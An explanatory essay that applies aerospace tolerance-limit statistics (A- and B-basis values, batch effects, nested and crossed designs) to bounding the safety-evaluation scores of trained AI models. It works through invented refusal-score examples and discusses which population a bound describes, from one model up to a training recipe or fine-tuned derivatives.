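# Which population a statistical bound on a trained AI model's behavior describes

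## Material allowables, batches and the sources of variation in AI models

A tolerance limit is a value that, with a stated confidence, lies below a stated share of all the measurements someone could take. Aircraft engineers use tolerance limits to decide how strong to assume a material is. They break a few dozen small pieces and calculate a strength that at least 90% (or 99%) of the material should exceed, with 95% confidence. The same arithmetic works on scores for how an AI model behaves, such as how well a chatbot's answers keep to a safety rule. In either case, the limit is meaningful only if the population it describes is specified. Aircraft engineers have settled on a population that includes material nobody has made yet. For an AI model, there are several possible populations, and they can lead to quite different limits.

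### Specimens, populations and basis values

A specimen is a piece of material that a laboratory prepares and tests, usually until it breaks. The recorded strengths are the sample. *Statistical Methods*, a chapter of the US military's composites handbook MIL-HDBK-17, defines the population as the set of measurements about which one wants to draw conclusions. (Composites here are plastics reinforced with fibers.) The population is larger than the sample because it includes measurements that nobody will ever take. The handbook's example is every possible tensile strength measurement on one composite at room temperature and 95% relative humidity, which specifies a material, a property and two test conditions.

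The simplest tolerance limit is the strength of the weakest specimen in a large enough sample. Suppose an engineer draws 29 specimens at random from a population and breaks them all. Each has a 90% chance of being stronger than the tenth percentile, the strength that a tenth of the population falls below. The chance that all 29 are stronger is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. So in more than 95% of such samples, the weakest specimen is no stronger than the tenth percentile, and the engineer can use its strength as the limit. With 28 specimens the chance is 5.2%, slightly too high for 95% confidence. A limit for 99% of the population takes 299 specimens. In a Wichita State University statistical report on one quartz-fabric composite, Castillo (2024) gives 29 and 299 as the minimum sample sizes for this method.

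The bound assumes that the 29 pieces were drawn at random from a population. If they came off a single roll of material, they are a random sample of that roll, and the bound holds for that roll.

Engineers call the 90% limit a B-basis value and the 99% limit an A-basis value. The handbook defines these as 95% lower confidence bounds on the tenth and first percentiles, respectively, of a specified population. The 95% describes the procedure. If engineers drew many samples and computed a limit from each, 95% of the limits would fall below the true percentile. The other 5% would be too high, and engineers may not be able to tell from a sample that its limit is one of these.

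With fewer specimens, engineers usually have to assume a shape for the distribution. MIL-HDBK-17 works through a material whose tensile strength follows the normal, bell-shaped curve, with a mean of 1000 megapascals (MPa) and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 125 MPa. A tenth of any normal distribution lies more than 1.282 standard deviations below the mean, so the tenth percentile is

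$$1000 - 1.282 \times 125 \approx 840 \text{ MPa}.$$

With unlimited data, that would be the B-basis value.

An engineer with ten specimens doesn't know that the population mean is 1000 MPa or that the standard deviation is 125 MPa, and has to estimate both from the sample. Subtracting 1.282 sample standard deviations from the sample mean would overshoot 840 MPa about half the time, but a B-basis value is allowed to overshoot in only 5% of samples, so the multiplier has to be larger. For ten specimens it is 2.355, and a sample with a mean of exactly 1000 and a standard deviation of exactly 125 would give 1000 − 2.355 × 125, or about 706 MPa. The 134 MPa between 706 and 840 is the allowance for not knowing the population's mean and standard deviation. The same sample mean and standard deviation would give about 778 MPa with 30 specimens and about 809 MPa with 100, although the material is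 no stronger.

Limits from small samples also vary a lot from one sample to the next. In the handbook's example, five measured strengths (226, 227, 226, 232 and 252 thousand pounds per square inch) give a B-basis value of 195. By the handbook's calculation, another five specimens could plausibly have given a B-basis value anywhere from 180 to 220.

### What the airworthiness rule requires

For large airplanes, US law sets which limit a designer needs in section 25.613 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Material strength properties and material design values*. Designers must set strength values statistically, from enough tests of material that meets an approved specification. Where a load passes through a single member whose failure would cost the component its structural integrity, the value must assure the material's strength with 99% probability and 95% confidence. Where other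 members could safely take up the load, the required probability falls to 90%, with the same confidence.

These levels match the A-basis and B-basis values, as *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook*, a draft policy statement from the Federal Aviation Administration, states explicitly. It defines a "material allowable" as a bulk material property derived from statistical analysis of data from a stable process. Designers then adjust the allowable for holes, notches, moisture and other conditions before they use it.

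The regulation does not specify a statistical method. According to the FAA's advisory circular *Material Strength Properties and Material Design Values* (2003), designers once had to use the A and B values in the military handbooks unless they had specific approval to use others, until an amendment replaced that requirement with the levels of probability and confidence. The Code of Federal Regulations dates the amendment to July 1990. The circular does advise manufacturers to cut their specimens from material made by production processes; the best material a laboratory can make belongs to a different population.

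One exception matters for AI. A designer may use a higher strength value if the manufacturer tests a specimen of each individual item before use and confirms that the item is strong enough. The regulation's term for this is "premium selection". The evidence then supports a claim about that item rather than about the material in general.

### Batches, and what a limit from several batches covers

*Objectives*, the opening chapter of MIL-HDBK-17, defines a batch of fiber or resin as a quantity from the same process with identical characteristics throughout, and a batch of composite as material made from one batch of fiber and one batch of resin. Specimens from one batch share its peculiarities, so if the resin came out slightly weak, all of them are slightly weak.

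MIL-HDBK-17 treats each measurement as the sum of three parts: an overall mean, a shift common to every specimen from the same batch, and variation specific to the specimen. Testing thousands of specimens from one batch gives a precise estimate of that batch's average, but almost no information about how far that average is from the material's overall mean. Estimating that distance requires more batches.

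Given data from several batches, the handbook's method produces a limit for a "randomly chosen observation from a randomly chosen future batch". This involves two random draws, first of a batch that does not exist yet and then of a specimen from it. The limit is meant to protect a designer whose next delivery is weaker on average than any batch in the test program, so the formulas for grouped data set a wider margin. An engineer could instead pool the specimens and ignore which batch each came from. That is fine when batches hardly differ, but otherwise, according to the handbook, the result can be too optimistic.

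The current civilian version of the handbook, CMH-17, sets minimum counts for batches as well as specimens. As Castillo reports them, a B-basis value needs at least 18 measurements from at least three batches, and an A-basis value at least 55 from at least five. A manufacturer cannot make up for a missing third batch by breaking more pieces of the first two. Castillo's own program had three batches, with resin from March, August and September 2023. For several properties those batches differed too much to pool, and Castillo recommended no B-basis value there, because CMH-17 recommends at least five batches for the method that then applies. (Test batches can also be more alike than later production will be, for which CMH-17 has a separate adjustment.)

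"Future batch" means only a batch from the same process. Castillo tells aircraft companies to assume that the data do not apply to material bought outside the named specification. The problem is worse with 3D-printed metal. According to the FAA draft, the metal's strength depends heavily on the manufacturing process, which can vary even between two machines of the same model, so manufacturers generally have to show that their own output matches the published data.

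### Fixed effects and random effects

Temperature and batch both shift a material's strength, but engineers treat them differently when making a claim about the material. MIL-HDBK-17 defines a fixed effect as a systematic shift that comes with a particular level of a condition and will recur in future data under that condition. Test temperature is its standard example. In one of Castillo's strength tests, the mean was 31% lower for wet specimens at 212°F than for dry ones at 70°F. Engineers therefore give each condition its own basis value, with one for hot and wet and another for room temperature and dry.

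A random effect is a shift caused by a factor that the experimenter does not control. Each level of the factor counts as one draw from an infinite population of levels. Batch is the usual example. A basis value needs to describe batches in general rather than any one tested batch, because the airplane will contain other batches.

Some factors can be treated as either fixed or random effects. The handbook's example is the fabricator, the company that turns raw material into parts. If the engineer names the fabricator in the claim, it is a fixed effect. If the few companies in the test represent all present and future fabricators, the differences between them are a random effect. The measurements are the same in both cases. The engineer has to decide whether the claim extends to companies that were not in the test, because no statistical method can determine this.

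The remaining scatter, such as the differences between specimens from one batch, is random error, which affects each measurement independently. Taking more measurements from one batch does not average out a shift that the whole batch shares, so the handbook recommends more subgroups over more measurements in each subgroup.

### Where chance enters the making and use of a language model

A language model takes any stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behavior depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers learned during training.

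Training a model starts with a recipe, which consists of the data, code, architecture and settings. People choose these and normally specify them in a claim, so the recipe is a fixed condition, much like a material specification. But in a claim about whatever models a company will build over the next two years, the recipe would be one draw from many, like the fabricator above.

A training run is one complete execution of the recipe. Its first and largest stage is usually pretraining, in which the computer starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The order of the data is also random, and some recipes randomly switch off parts of the network at each step. A random seed, a number that fixes these pseudo-random choices, makes the run repeatable in principle. Some variation can remain even with a fixed seed, because processors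 working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which produces small rounding differences that affect every later step.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers commonly train the model on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model samples its answers randomly, so the final weights depend partly on which answers it happened to produce. When people do the grading, a different group would have given somewhat different scores.

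A developer can post-train one pretrained model many times, so post-training runs are nested within a pretraining run. Composites have the same structure, since manufacturers cure several panels from one batch and cut several specimens from each panel. MIL-HDBK-17 notes that if every batch in a test at a single condition supplies only one panel, the engineer cannot separate batch variation from panel variation, and the "between-batch" variation is the sum of both. Similarly, someone who reruns a whole training pipeline with new seeds and tests only the final models can measure the spread between models, but not how much of it arose in pretraining.

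During either stage, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at the time of saving, and eventually releases one. The developer chooses that checkpoint deliberately rather than at random, although chance has some effect on the test scores used to choose it.

Once the weights are fixed, the remaining variation comes from use. A claim about the model's behavior needs a prompt distribution, meaning the set of user inputs it covers and how often each occurs. The claim can also include the developer's standing instructions to the model as a condition, just as a materials test result includes the test temperature. The software picks each token of an answer at random according to the model's probabilities, so one prompt can yield many answers. Always choosing the most probable token removes nearly all of this randomness. A person or another model then scores the answer, and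 inconsistent scoring adds more variation, as imperfect strength tests do for composites.

The counting argument for 29 specimens works at any of these levels. A tester could score 29 answers to one prompt, one answer to each of 29 random prompts, or one answer from each of 29 training runs, each given a new random prompt. In all three cases, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of a population would score no lower than the lowest score observed, but the population is different in each case. The table lists the main candidate populations.

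| Counterpart of the batch | Counterpart of the specimen | What specimens from one batch share | 90% of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one model, one prompt) | One sampled answer | No grouping | Answers this model would give to this prompt |
| Prompt | One sampled answer to that prompt | The wording and subject of the request | Answers this model would give across the prompt distribution |
| Checkpoint | One scored answer from that checkpoint | The weights at one moment of one run | Answers from the states this run passes through |
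| Random seed for post-training only | One scored answer from the resulting model | The luck of one post-training | Answers from all the models that post-training could make out of one pretrained model |
| Full training run | One scored answer from that run's final model | The luck of one run from start to finish | Answers from all the models the recipe could produce |

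## How a bound changes when measurements come from several runs

A developer would have to train 29 models to bound everything a recipe could produce with the 29-specimen method. It costs less to train a few models and take several scores from each, as aircraft engineers do when they cut several specimens from each of a few batches. But the same chance variation in a training run affects every score from that model, so 30 scores from five runs are weaker evidence about the recipe than 30 scores from 30 runs. The size of this gap depends on how much the runs differ.

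### Variation between runs and within runs

MIL-HDBK-17's description of a measurement as a sum of three parts carries over directly to training runs:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th score from run $i$, and $\mu$ is the average over all the runs the recipe could produce. The run effect $b_i$ is run $i$'s average minus $\mu$, and $e_{ij}$ is the score minus its run's average. In this statistical model, $b_i$ and $e_{ij}$ are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero. Their variances are the between-run variance $\sigma_b^2$ and the within-run variance $\sigma_e^2$, so a single score from a new run has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2$.

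The between-run share of that sum is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

which is also the correlation between two scores from the same run. If $r$ is 0, all runs have the same average, and a second score from one run is as informative as a score from a new run. If $r$ is 1, all scores from a run are identical and the second one adds nothing.

A bound calculated from one batch may not hold for other batches. *A User's Guide to RECIPE* (Vangel, 1994), the manual for a program that calculates tolerance limits from grouped data, lists the tensile strengths of 31 graphite/epoxy specimens from six batches. The five specimens from the first batch have a mean of 339 and give a B-basis value of 311, a strength that only about a tenth of the population should fall below. Of the 26 specimens from the other batches, 12 were weaker than 311. The first batch was the strongest of the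 six, but nobody could have known that from its five specimens alone. When the data come from a single batch, RECIPE prints a warning that it has assumed the variance between batches to be negligible.

Vangel's program returns 272 when it uses all six batches and accounts for the grouping. Treating the 31 specimens as one random sample would give about 287. In these data $r$ is about 0.55, so slightly more than half the variance is between batches.

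### What extra scores from the same run are worth

MIL-HDBK-17 has a rule for planning a test with several batches. Suppose $n$ independent specimens would give a limit that is stable enough from one test to the next. If the engineer tests $J$ specimens from each batch, the number needed for about the same stability is

$$n\,[(J-1)\,r + 1].$$

The factor in brackets appears because the variance of the overall mean is larger by exactly that factor when specimens come in groups of $J$.

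Nobody knows $r$ when planning the test, and the handbook suggests 1/2 as adequate for most purposes. In its example, an engineer who would need 15 independent specimens plans to test three per batch. The factor is 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2, so the engineer needs 30 specimens from ten batches.

The rule also limits how much one batch can contribute. $J$ specimens from one batch are equivalent to $J/[(J-1)r+1]$ independent ones, which approaches $1/r$ as $J$ grows. If $r$ is 1/2, a batch can never count for more than two independent specimens. Likewise, with the same $r$ for training runs, a million scores from one model would estimate the recipe's average about as well as one score from each of two models.

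### A limit from five runs, step by step

In an invented example, a developer trains five models from one recipe, changing only the random seed. The developer tests each model six times, each time on a new random set of several hundred harmful requests. The refusal score is the percentage of requests that the model declines. The 30 scores average 94.

The calculation uses analysis of variance, which splits the variation in the scores into two mean squares. For the within-run mean square, the developer squares each score's distance from its own run's average, adds up the squares and divides by 25 (30 scores minus five runs). Suppose this comes to 1. For the between-run mean square, the developer squares each run average's distance from the overall average of 94, adds up the squares, multiplies by 6 (the scores per run) and divides by 4 (the runs minus one). Suppose this comes to 10.

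If the runs did not differ, both mean squares would estimate the same variance and their ratio would be near 1. Real differences between runs increase only the between-run mean square, by six times the between-run variance. The estimated between-run variance is therefore (10 − 1)/6 = 1.5. Adding the within-run variance of 1 gives a total of 2.5, so $r$ is 0.6 and the standard deviation of a score from a new run is

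$$S = \sqrt{2.5} = 1.581.$$

Next comes the multiplier. For 30 independent measurements the B-basis multiplier is $k_0 = 1.777$, and for five it is $k_1 = 3.407$. The developer has something in between. With $u$ for the ratio of the mean squares, MIL-HDBK-17's formula is

$$T = \frac{k_0 - k_1/\sqrt{J} + (k_1 - k_0)\,w}{1 - 1/\sqrt{J}}, \qquad w = \sqrt{\frac{u}{u + J - 1}}.$$

If $u$ is 1, $T$ equals $k_0$, and the scores count as 30 independent ones. As $u$ grows, $T$ approaches $k_1$, and each run counts as a single measurement. (A ratio below 1 is set to 1.) Here $w = \sqrt{10/15} = 0.816$, and

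$$T = \frac{1.777 - 1.391 + 1.331}{0.592} = 2.90.$$

The B-basis value, 94 − 2.90 × 1.581 = 89.4, is a lower limit for a random score from a random future run. If the developer trained a new model for every test, at least 90% of the scores should be above 89.4, with 95% confidence.

The table compares this with other ways to obtain or analyze 30 scores. Every row has a mean of 94. Rows with several runs have an estimated variance of 1.5 between runs and 1 within runs, and the single run has a standard deviation of 1.

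| Scores | Calculation | B-basis value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 from one run | 94 − 1.777 × 1 | 92.2 | More scores from that run |
| 10 from each of three runs | 94 − 4.87 × 1.581 | 86.3 | Scores from new runs |
| 6 from each of five runs | 94 − 2.90 × 1.581 | 89.4 | Scores from new runs |
| 3 from each of ten runs | 94 − 2.16 × 1.581 | 90.6 | Scores from new runs |
| 1 from each of 30 runs | 94 − 1.777 × 1.581 | 91.2 | Scores from new runs |
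| 6 from each of five runs, pooled as if independent | 94 − 1.777 × 1.497 | 91.3 | Neither: it treats five runs as 30 |

The 92.2 in the first row is a correct limit for the one model, but it would be unreliable as a limit for the recipe. If the true variances were 1.5 and 1, limits calculated this way would exceed the recipe's true tenth percentile about 58% of the time. A B-basis value may do so at most 5% of the time.

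Pooling is less bad but still fails. The standard deviation of the 30 scores, 1.497, is only a little too low. Most of the error comes from the multiplier of 1.777, which is right only if the 30 scores are independent. With the same true variances, pooled limits from five runs of six scores each would be too high about a quarter of the time. Engineers working with composite materials made this mistake too. *Design Allowables from Regression Models Using Data from Several Batches* (Vangel, 1996) described combining the batches as the usual approach.

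A limit can be low because there were few runs, even if the models behave well. If the developer knew that the recipe's mean was 94 and its standard deviation 1.581, the limit would be the tenth percentile itself, 92.0. The other 2.6 points of the margin in the five-run limit allow for how poorly five runs show the variation between runs. With three runs, this allowance grows to 5.7 points. Spreading the same number of scores over more runs shrinks the allowance, but a new run, like a new batch, costs far more than a few more measurements.

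### How far to trust the calculation

The 95% confidence is approximate, because the right multiplier depends on the true $r$ and a few batches give only a poor estimate of it. Vangel checked the method by simulating an example with five batches from two manufacturers. The actual confidence ranged from about 93% to 97% across values of $r$ from 0 to 1, which is close enough for most purposes.

The assumption that run averages follow a normal curve worries me more for AI than for composites.

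According to MIL-HDBK-17, a useful test of the assumption that batch averages follow a bell curve requires data from at least twenty batches. Suppose one training run in twenty produces a model that refuses far fewer harmful requests than the rest. Five runs would include no such model 77% of the time, and the developer would then calculate a reassuring limit from five similar averages. The formula fits a bell curve to the spread among those five averages, so the limit would not account for the rare bad run.

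The method is impractical with very few batches because its results can be extremely conservative. For this reason, Castillo treated the values from three batches only as estimates. The handbook does not use the method for two batches. If the two clearly differ, it tells engineers to get more batches or, in the meantime, to calculate a value for each batch separately and use the lower one.

An engineer with few batches can sometimes use another manufacturer's data to help estimate the variance. In the two-manufacturer example, the second manufacturer had only two batches of three specimens, with a mean of 88.6. Vangel reports that these data alone would give a B-basis value of 34.6, which is useless for design. Analyzing both manufacturers together, with separate means but the same two variances, raises the value to 71.9. A developer with two runs of a new recipe could similarly analyze them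 together with runs of an older recipe. The gain depends entirely on the assumption that both recipes vary equally from run to run, which is hard to check with only two runs of the new one.

### Testing whether batches can be pooled

Aircraft engineers decide whether to use the grouped calculation by first applying the k-sample Anderson-Darling test, which checks whether several batches could have come from one population. They sort all the measurements together. At each value, the test compares the number of measurements from a batch below it with the number expected if the batch matched the combined data. It squares these differences, gives extra weight to those near the extremes, and adds them up over all values and batches.

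The resulting statistic averages about 1 when the populations are identical. If it exceeds a critical value, which happens by chance only 5% of the time, the engineer concludes that the batches differ. Otherwise, MIL-HDBK-17 allows the engineer to treat the data as one sample. In its worked example, ten batches of three specimens give a statistic of 1.24, which is below the critical value of 1.37, so the engineer can pool them.

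A small test can easily miss a real difference between batches. The handbook's F test, which compares the ratio of the two mean squares with a critical value, gives a rough idea of how easily, because its error rates are simple to calculate. With three batches of six specimens, enough to meet the minimum for a B-basis value, and $r$ set to 1/2, the handbook's planning value, the ratio would exceed the critical value of 3.68 only about 60% of the time. In the other 40%, an engineer relying on this test would pool batches whose averages vary as much as the specimens within them. If $r$ were 1/3, the test would miss the difference 58% of the time.

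Passing a test for differences between batches does not prove that they share a distribution. The documentation for *ad_ksample*, an R function that runs the Anderson-Darling test, has an example with 18 specimens from three batches. The test finds no significant difference, and the program prints the conclusion that the samples come from the same distribution, but the result shows only that these 18 specimens do not rule that out.

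When pooled data on composite materials vary suspiciously little, Castillo also calculates limits with a larger standard deviation, at least 6% of the mean, as a partial safeguard. One reason is that manufacturers often make all the test batches within two or three weeks, sometimes from the same raw ingredients, so they "may not truly be multiple batches". Five chatbots post-trained from one pretrained model have the same problem if the claim is about the whole training recipe.

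For training runs, the simplest solution is to skip the pooling test and always use the grouped formula. If the ratio of mean squares is 1 or less, the formula uses the ordinary multiplier anyway. The drawback is that the limit is lower than necessary when identical runs happen to look different.

### Giving every run the same prompts

Statisticians call a design nested when each specimen comes from a single batch. The refusal example was nested too, because every test used fresh requests. But a tester can also give the same prompts to every model, which is called a crossed design. A materials laboratory cannot do this with a specimen, which belongs to one batch and usually breaks in the test.

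Reusing prompts breaks the simple model. If a prompt is unusually hard, it lowers the scores of all the runs together, so scores from different runs are no longer independent. The tester now has four sources of variation to consider:

- **Run:** some runs do better than others on average.
- **Prompt:** some prompts are harder than others for all runs.
- **Run-by-prompt:** one run does unusually well or badly on a particular prompt, beyond what the run's average and the prompt's difficulty would predict.
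- **Sampling:** one model gives different answers to the same prompt.

With $R$ runs, $P$ prompts and $S$ sampled answers from each run to each prompt, the variance of the overall mean score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run-by-prompt}}^2}{RP} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{sampling}}^2}{RPS}.$$

Each variance is divided by the number of independent draws of that kind. More prompts reduce every term except the between-run term, which only more runs can reduce.

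Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each answer gets a score from 0 to 100. The standard deviations are 3 points for runs, 30 for prompts, 15 for run-by-prompt and 30 for sampling, and each run answers each prompt five times. The standard error, the square root of the total variance, is the typical distance between the measured mean and the recipe's true mean.

| Runs | Prompts | Answers in total | Run term | Prompt term | Run-by-prompt term | Sampling term | Standard error |
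|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2.25 | 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.045 | 1.8 |

Runs have by far the smallest standard deviation of the four sources of variation, but they account for most of the error because the test includes so few of them. Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the error, while adding three runs cuts it by almost half and takes fewer than half as many answers as the 10,000-prompt test.

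If the claim is about the one model that the developer trained, the standard error doesn't include the run term. It is then 1.1 with 1,000 prompts and 0.36 with 10,000, so the extra prompts are well worth having. A tester with 1,000 prompts and only one run would calculate 1.1 even if the claim were about the recipe, and could not tell from the scores that the standard error for the recipe is 3.2.

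Whether to reuse prompts across runs depends on whether the tester wants to estimate the recipe's mean or compare runs. If each of the four runs had its own 1,000 prompts, the standard error for the recipe's mean would fall from 1.8 to 1.6 points, because the test would cover 4,000 prompts. Shared prompts are better for comparing runs, since a hard prompt affects both runs equally. The standard error of the measured difference between two particular runs is 0.9 points with shared prompts and 1.6 with separate ones.

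These are errors in a mean. A tolerance limit for individual scores is harder to compute, because Vangel's program allows for only one random grouping, such as batches, and here both runs and prompts are random. One solution is to fix the prompt set as a condition of the claim and average each run's scores over it. Each run then gives one number, and the ordinary multipliers apply (3.407 for five runs). The resulting limit covers the average score of a future run on those same prompts, but not other prompts or individual answers.

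### Confounding

Two sources of variation are confounded when the design of a test makes it impossible to separate their effects. For example, if each batch supplies only one panel, variation between batches can't be separated from variation between panels. The estimate of between-batch variance is then too high, and according to MIL-HDBK-17 the basis value may be lower than it should be, which is an error on the safe side.

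Other designs can instead make the basis values somewhat too high. If engineers test each batch at several temperatures, with a separate panel for each temperature, the handbook's formulas count the variance between panels as part of the scatter within batches. The handbook considers this less serious, mainly because the calculation still treats batches, the main concern, correctly.

In AI tests, the design determines which effects a tester can separate:

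- If each run gets its own prompt set, a low average could mean a bad run or hard prompts. Testing each run on several random sets, as in the refusal example, separates the two.
- If each run answers each prompt only once, the tester cannot tell a run's particular trouble with a prompt from an unlucky answer. Repeated answers separate them.
- If a developer compares two recipes with one run of each, the effect of the recipe is confounded with the luck of the runs. With a between-run standard deviation of 3 points, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 4 points, so a 4-point gain is weak evidence for the new recipe, however many prompts the test includes.

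Confounding matters less when one of the two sources of variation is known to be small. MIL-HDBK-17 notes that panels from the same batch sometimes differ about as much as panels from different batches. An engineer can then reasonably test several panels from one batch instead of several batches, which is much cheaper. Similarly, a language model developer could repeat only the post-training, starting each time from the same pretrained model. This would be a good substitute for full training runs if pretraining added little variation, but the developer would have to pretrain more than once to find that out.

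## The deployed model or every model the process could produce

Training a large model several times is expensive, and a developer normally releases only one of the results. So it is reasonable to ask why the others should matter to a safety claim. The argument for ignoring them is short:

1. A safety bound should describe what people will actually use.
2. People will use one set of weights, and every server runs an exact copy of it.
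3. Testers can test those weights directly.

If all of this is true, the training run is a fixed condition of the claim, like the temperature in a strength test. Only the prompts and sampled answers vary, so only they need a population. The "premium selection" exception in US aviation rules is based on similar reasoning.

A bound on the recipe can also describe the released model poorly. In the invented refusal example, the recipe's mean was 94 and 90% of its scores were above 92.0. About one run in 44 has an average of 91.55 or lower, which is at least two standard deviations below the mean. In a model with an average of 91.55, about two thirds of the scores are below 92.0. The bound still holds for the recipe, but people using this model don't benefit from the better models the recipe could have produced.

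The argument is right for many claims. But each of its premises fails in some cases, and the failures call for different populations.

### Earlier versions of the distinction

Statisticians separated claims about a product from claims about a process long before language models existed. Deming (1942), in *On a classification of the problems of statistical inference*, distinguished predictions about an existing product from predictions about one that may not exist yet. Evidence for the second kind comes from other products of the same or similar processes.

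Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, called the two kinds of investigation enumerative and analytic studies. A buyer who samples a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it is doing an enumerative study, because the decision concerns that ore, while a farmer who compares varieties of wheat is doing an analytic one, because the decision concerns future harvests. Deming distinguished them by whether measuring everything would answer the question. Assaying the whole shipload would settle the price, but measuring all of last week's factory output would not show how next week's will turn out. Likewise, scoring every answer a model ever gives would show how that model behaved, but not how another training run would turn out.

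Deming criticized a textbook exercise that compared the burning times of ten items from one batch and nine from another. The exercise didn't specify whether its conclusion was about the two batches or the processes that made them. Deming thought that only the processes could matter, since the test had burned up the items. Testing leaves a language model intact, so a claim about the tested model itself is much more useful than a claim about the burned items.

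The statistician R. A. Fisher (1922) described populations more abstractly in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*. He treated data as a random sample from a "hypothetical infinite population" of all the numbers that the same causal conditions would produce. A one-sixth chance of throwing a five means that a sixth of an infinite number of throws would be fives if the die stayed in its original condition, even though a real die would wear out. Fisher thought every practical statistician should frequently ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?"

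In an AI test, the weights are among the causal conditions if all the scores come from one model, but not if each score comes from a new training run. Fisher's account permits both populations, even if nobody will ever train another model from the recipe, and gives no reason to prefer either. In *Theory of statistical estimation*, Fisher (1925) conceded that the idea of an infinite hypothetical population needed a more precise logical specification.

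Machine learning has had its own version of the distinction since the 1990s. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, separates questions about a classifier (a finished program that sorts inputs into categories) from questions about the learning algorithm that produced it. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells puts the same classifier in every instrument, so it needs to know how accurate that classifier is. If a company sells an email program with a junk filter, each customer's filter keeps learning from the messages that the customer marks as junk, so the company has to choose a learning algorithm without seeing the filters it will produce.

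With enough data, the blood-cell company can test its classifier on fresh examples and calculate an ordinary confidence interval. The email company has to run its training algorithm several times, because the results vary with the training data and sometimes with the random starting weights.

A developer trying to answer one of these questions can answer the other by mistake. In cross-validation, a developer with little data trains on most of it, tests on the rest, repeats this with a different part held out each time, and averages the test errors. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for linear models the result estimates the average error of models trained on many possible training sets, rather than the error of the final model.

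Software engineers applied the same idea to programs written by people. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treat a program as a random draw from everything that a population of programmers would write to one specification. The population may be real, or a "conceptual" one that represents many repetitions of the same project. For a particular program, $v(x)$ is 1 if the program fails on input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The function $\theta(x)$ is the share of the whole population that fails on $x$, and $Q$ is the distribution of inputs in use. This gives two failure probabilities:

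$$\int v(x)\,dQ \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int \theta(x)\,dQ.$$

The first belongs to the program in hand, and the second is the average over all the programs the process could have produced. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to hardware, where engineers want to know the reliability of one device but usually have to predict it from tests of other devices of the same type.

A follow-up by Littlewood and Miller (1989), *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, shows that the choice of program and the choice of input play interchangeable roles in this probability model. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each input, the average of a row is one program's failure rate, and the average of a column is the share of programs that fail on one input. So the reason to treat prompts as random and training runs as fixed has to come from how people use the AI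 model, not from the mathematics. They will send it a great many prompts but use only one set of weights.

### Claims about training methods and future models

Some claims are about a training process rather than a model in use. A researcher who reports that a new post-training method makes models refuse more harmful requests expects other people to apply the method with their own seeds and often their own pretrained models. Results from one run can't show how much of the improvement was luck. A developer deciding whether to begin a training run also has to estimate the result before there are any weights to test.

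A defender of the argument can reply that these are separate claims, and that the developer can test each future model once it exists. This is a good reply if the developer tests every model and withholds those that fail. A bound on the recipe would then mainly help predict how often an expensive training run will be wasted. The reply is weaker when a model could do harm before its release test, for example during training or internal use.

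Claims about a process depend on future conditions. Deming writes that a larger sample can reduce the sampling error in an enumerative study to any level, but that the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study is impossible to compute, because nobody has enough data to predict those conditions. He quotes an airline's letter promising that nine aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and asks how past tests could cover every condition to be met in the future.

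The tolerance limits for future batches assume that those batches come from the same process, but AI developers often change the data or the code before the next large run. "Every model this recipe could produce" may then be a population that nobody ever samples again, and a claim about the next recipe depends on a judgment that the two recipes are similar. That judgment can be reasonable. Deming describes a railway that carried iron ore, where two years of tests showed little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight per car. The engineers used the result because they knew the railway well enough to be confident that the next years would be similar.

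### Fine-tuned and updated models

Soon after a model is released, people are often using more than one set of weights. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, produces new weights and can weaken the original safety training even when the examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which 100 harmless examples were enough to severely degrade a model's safety.

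Fine-tuning a small model also takes little computing power. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of fine-tuning in several languages, produced 45 fine-tuned models in about 44 hours of training on one Apple laptop. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that were tagged as derivatives of four small models.

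The obvious reply is to test the new weights. *Lost in Refusal* recommends repeating the safety evaluation in every language the model will serve before releasing even a harmless fine-tune. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety document whose results apply only to one release and checkpoint. Anyone who modifies the model would have to supply new evaluations. Each new model then has its own bound, and the original argument applies to each separately.

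This works for a company that controls every version, but it is less convincing for thousands of derivatives made by strangers, many of whom will never run a safety test. Retesting can also give an unclear result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently, that automated graders are unreliable on such answers, and that the apparent effect of fine-tuning can depend on the benchmark and grader.

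A developer who wants to claim that derivatives of its model remain safe needs a population of derivatives rather than training runs. Every derivative starts from the released weights, so it doesn't matter to the people fine-tuning them how another pretraining run would have turned out. The sample should also be random, or at least representative. *Safety Direction Adapter* evaluated nine models from one family and five from another, favoring well-documented ones and deliberately including some with their safeguards removed. This variety is useful for testing a repair method, but an average over these models would not estimate the average for all 2,700.

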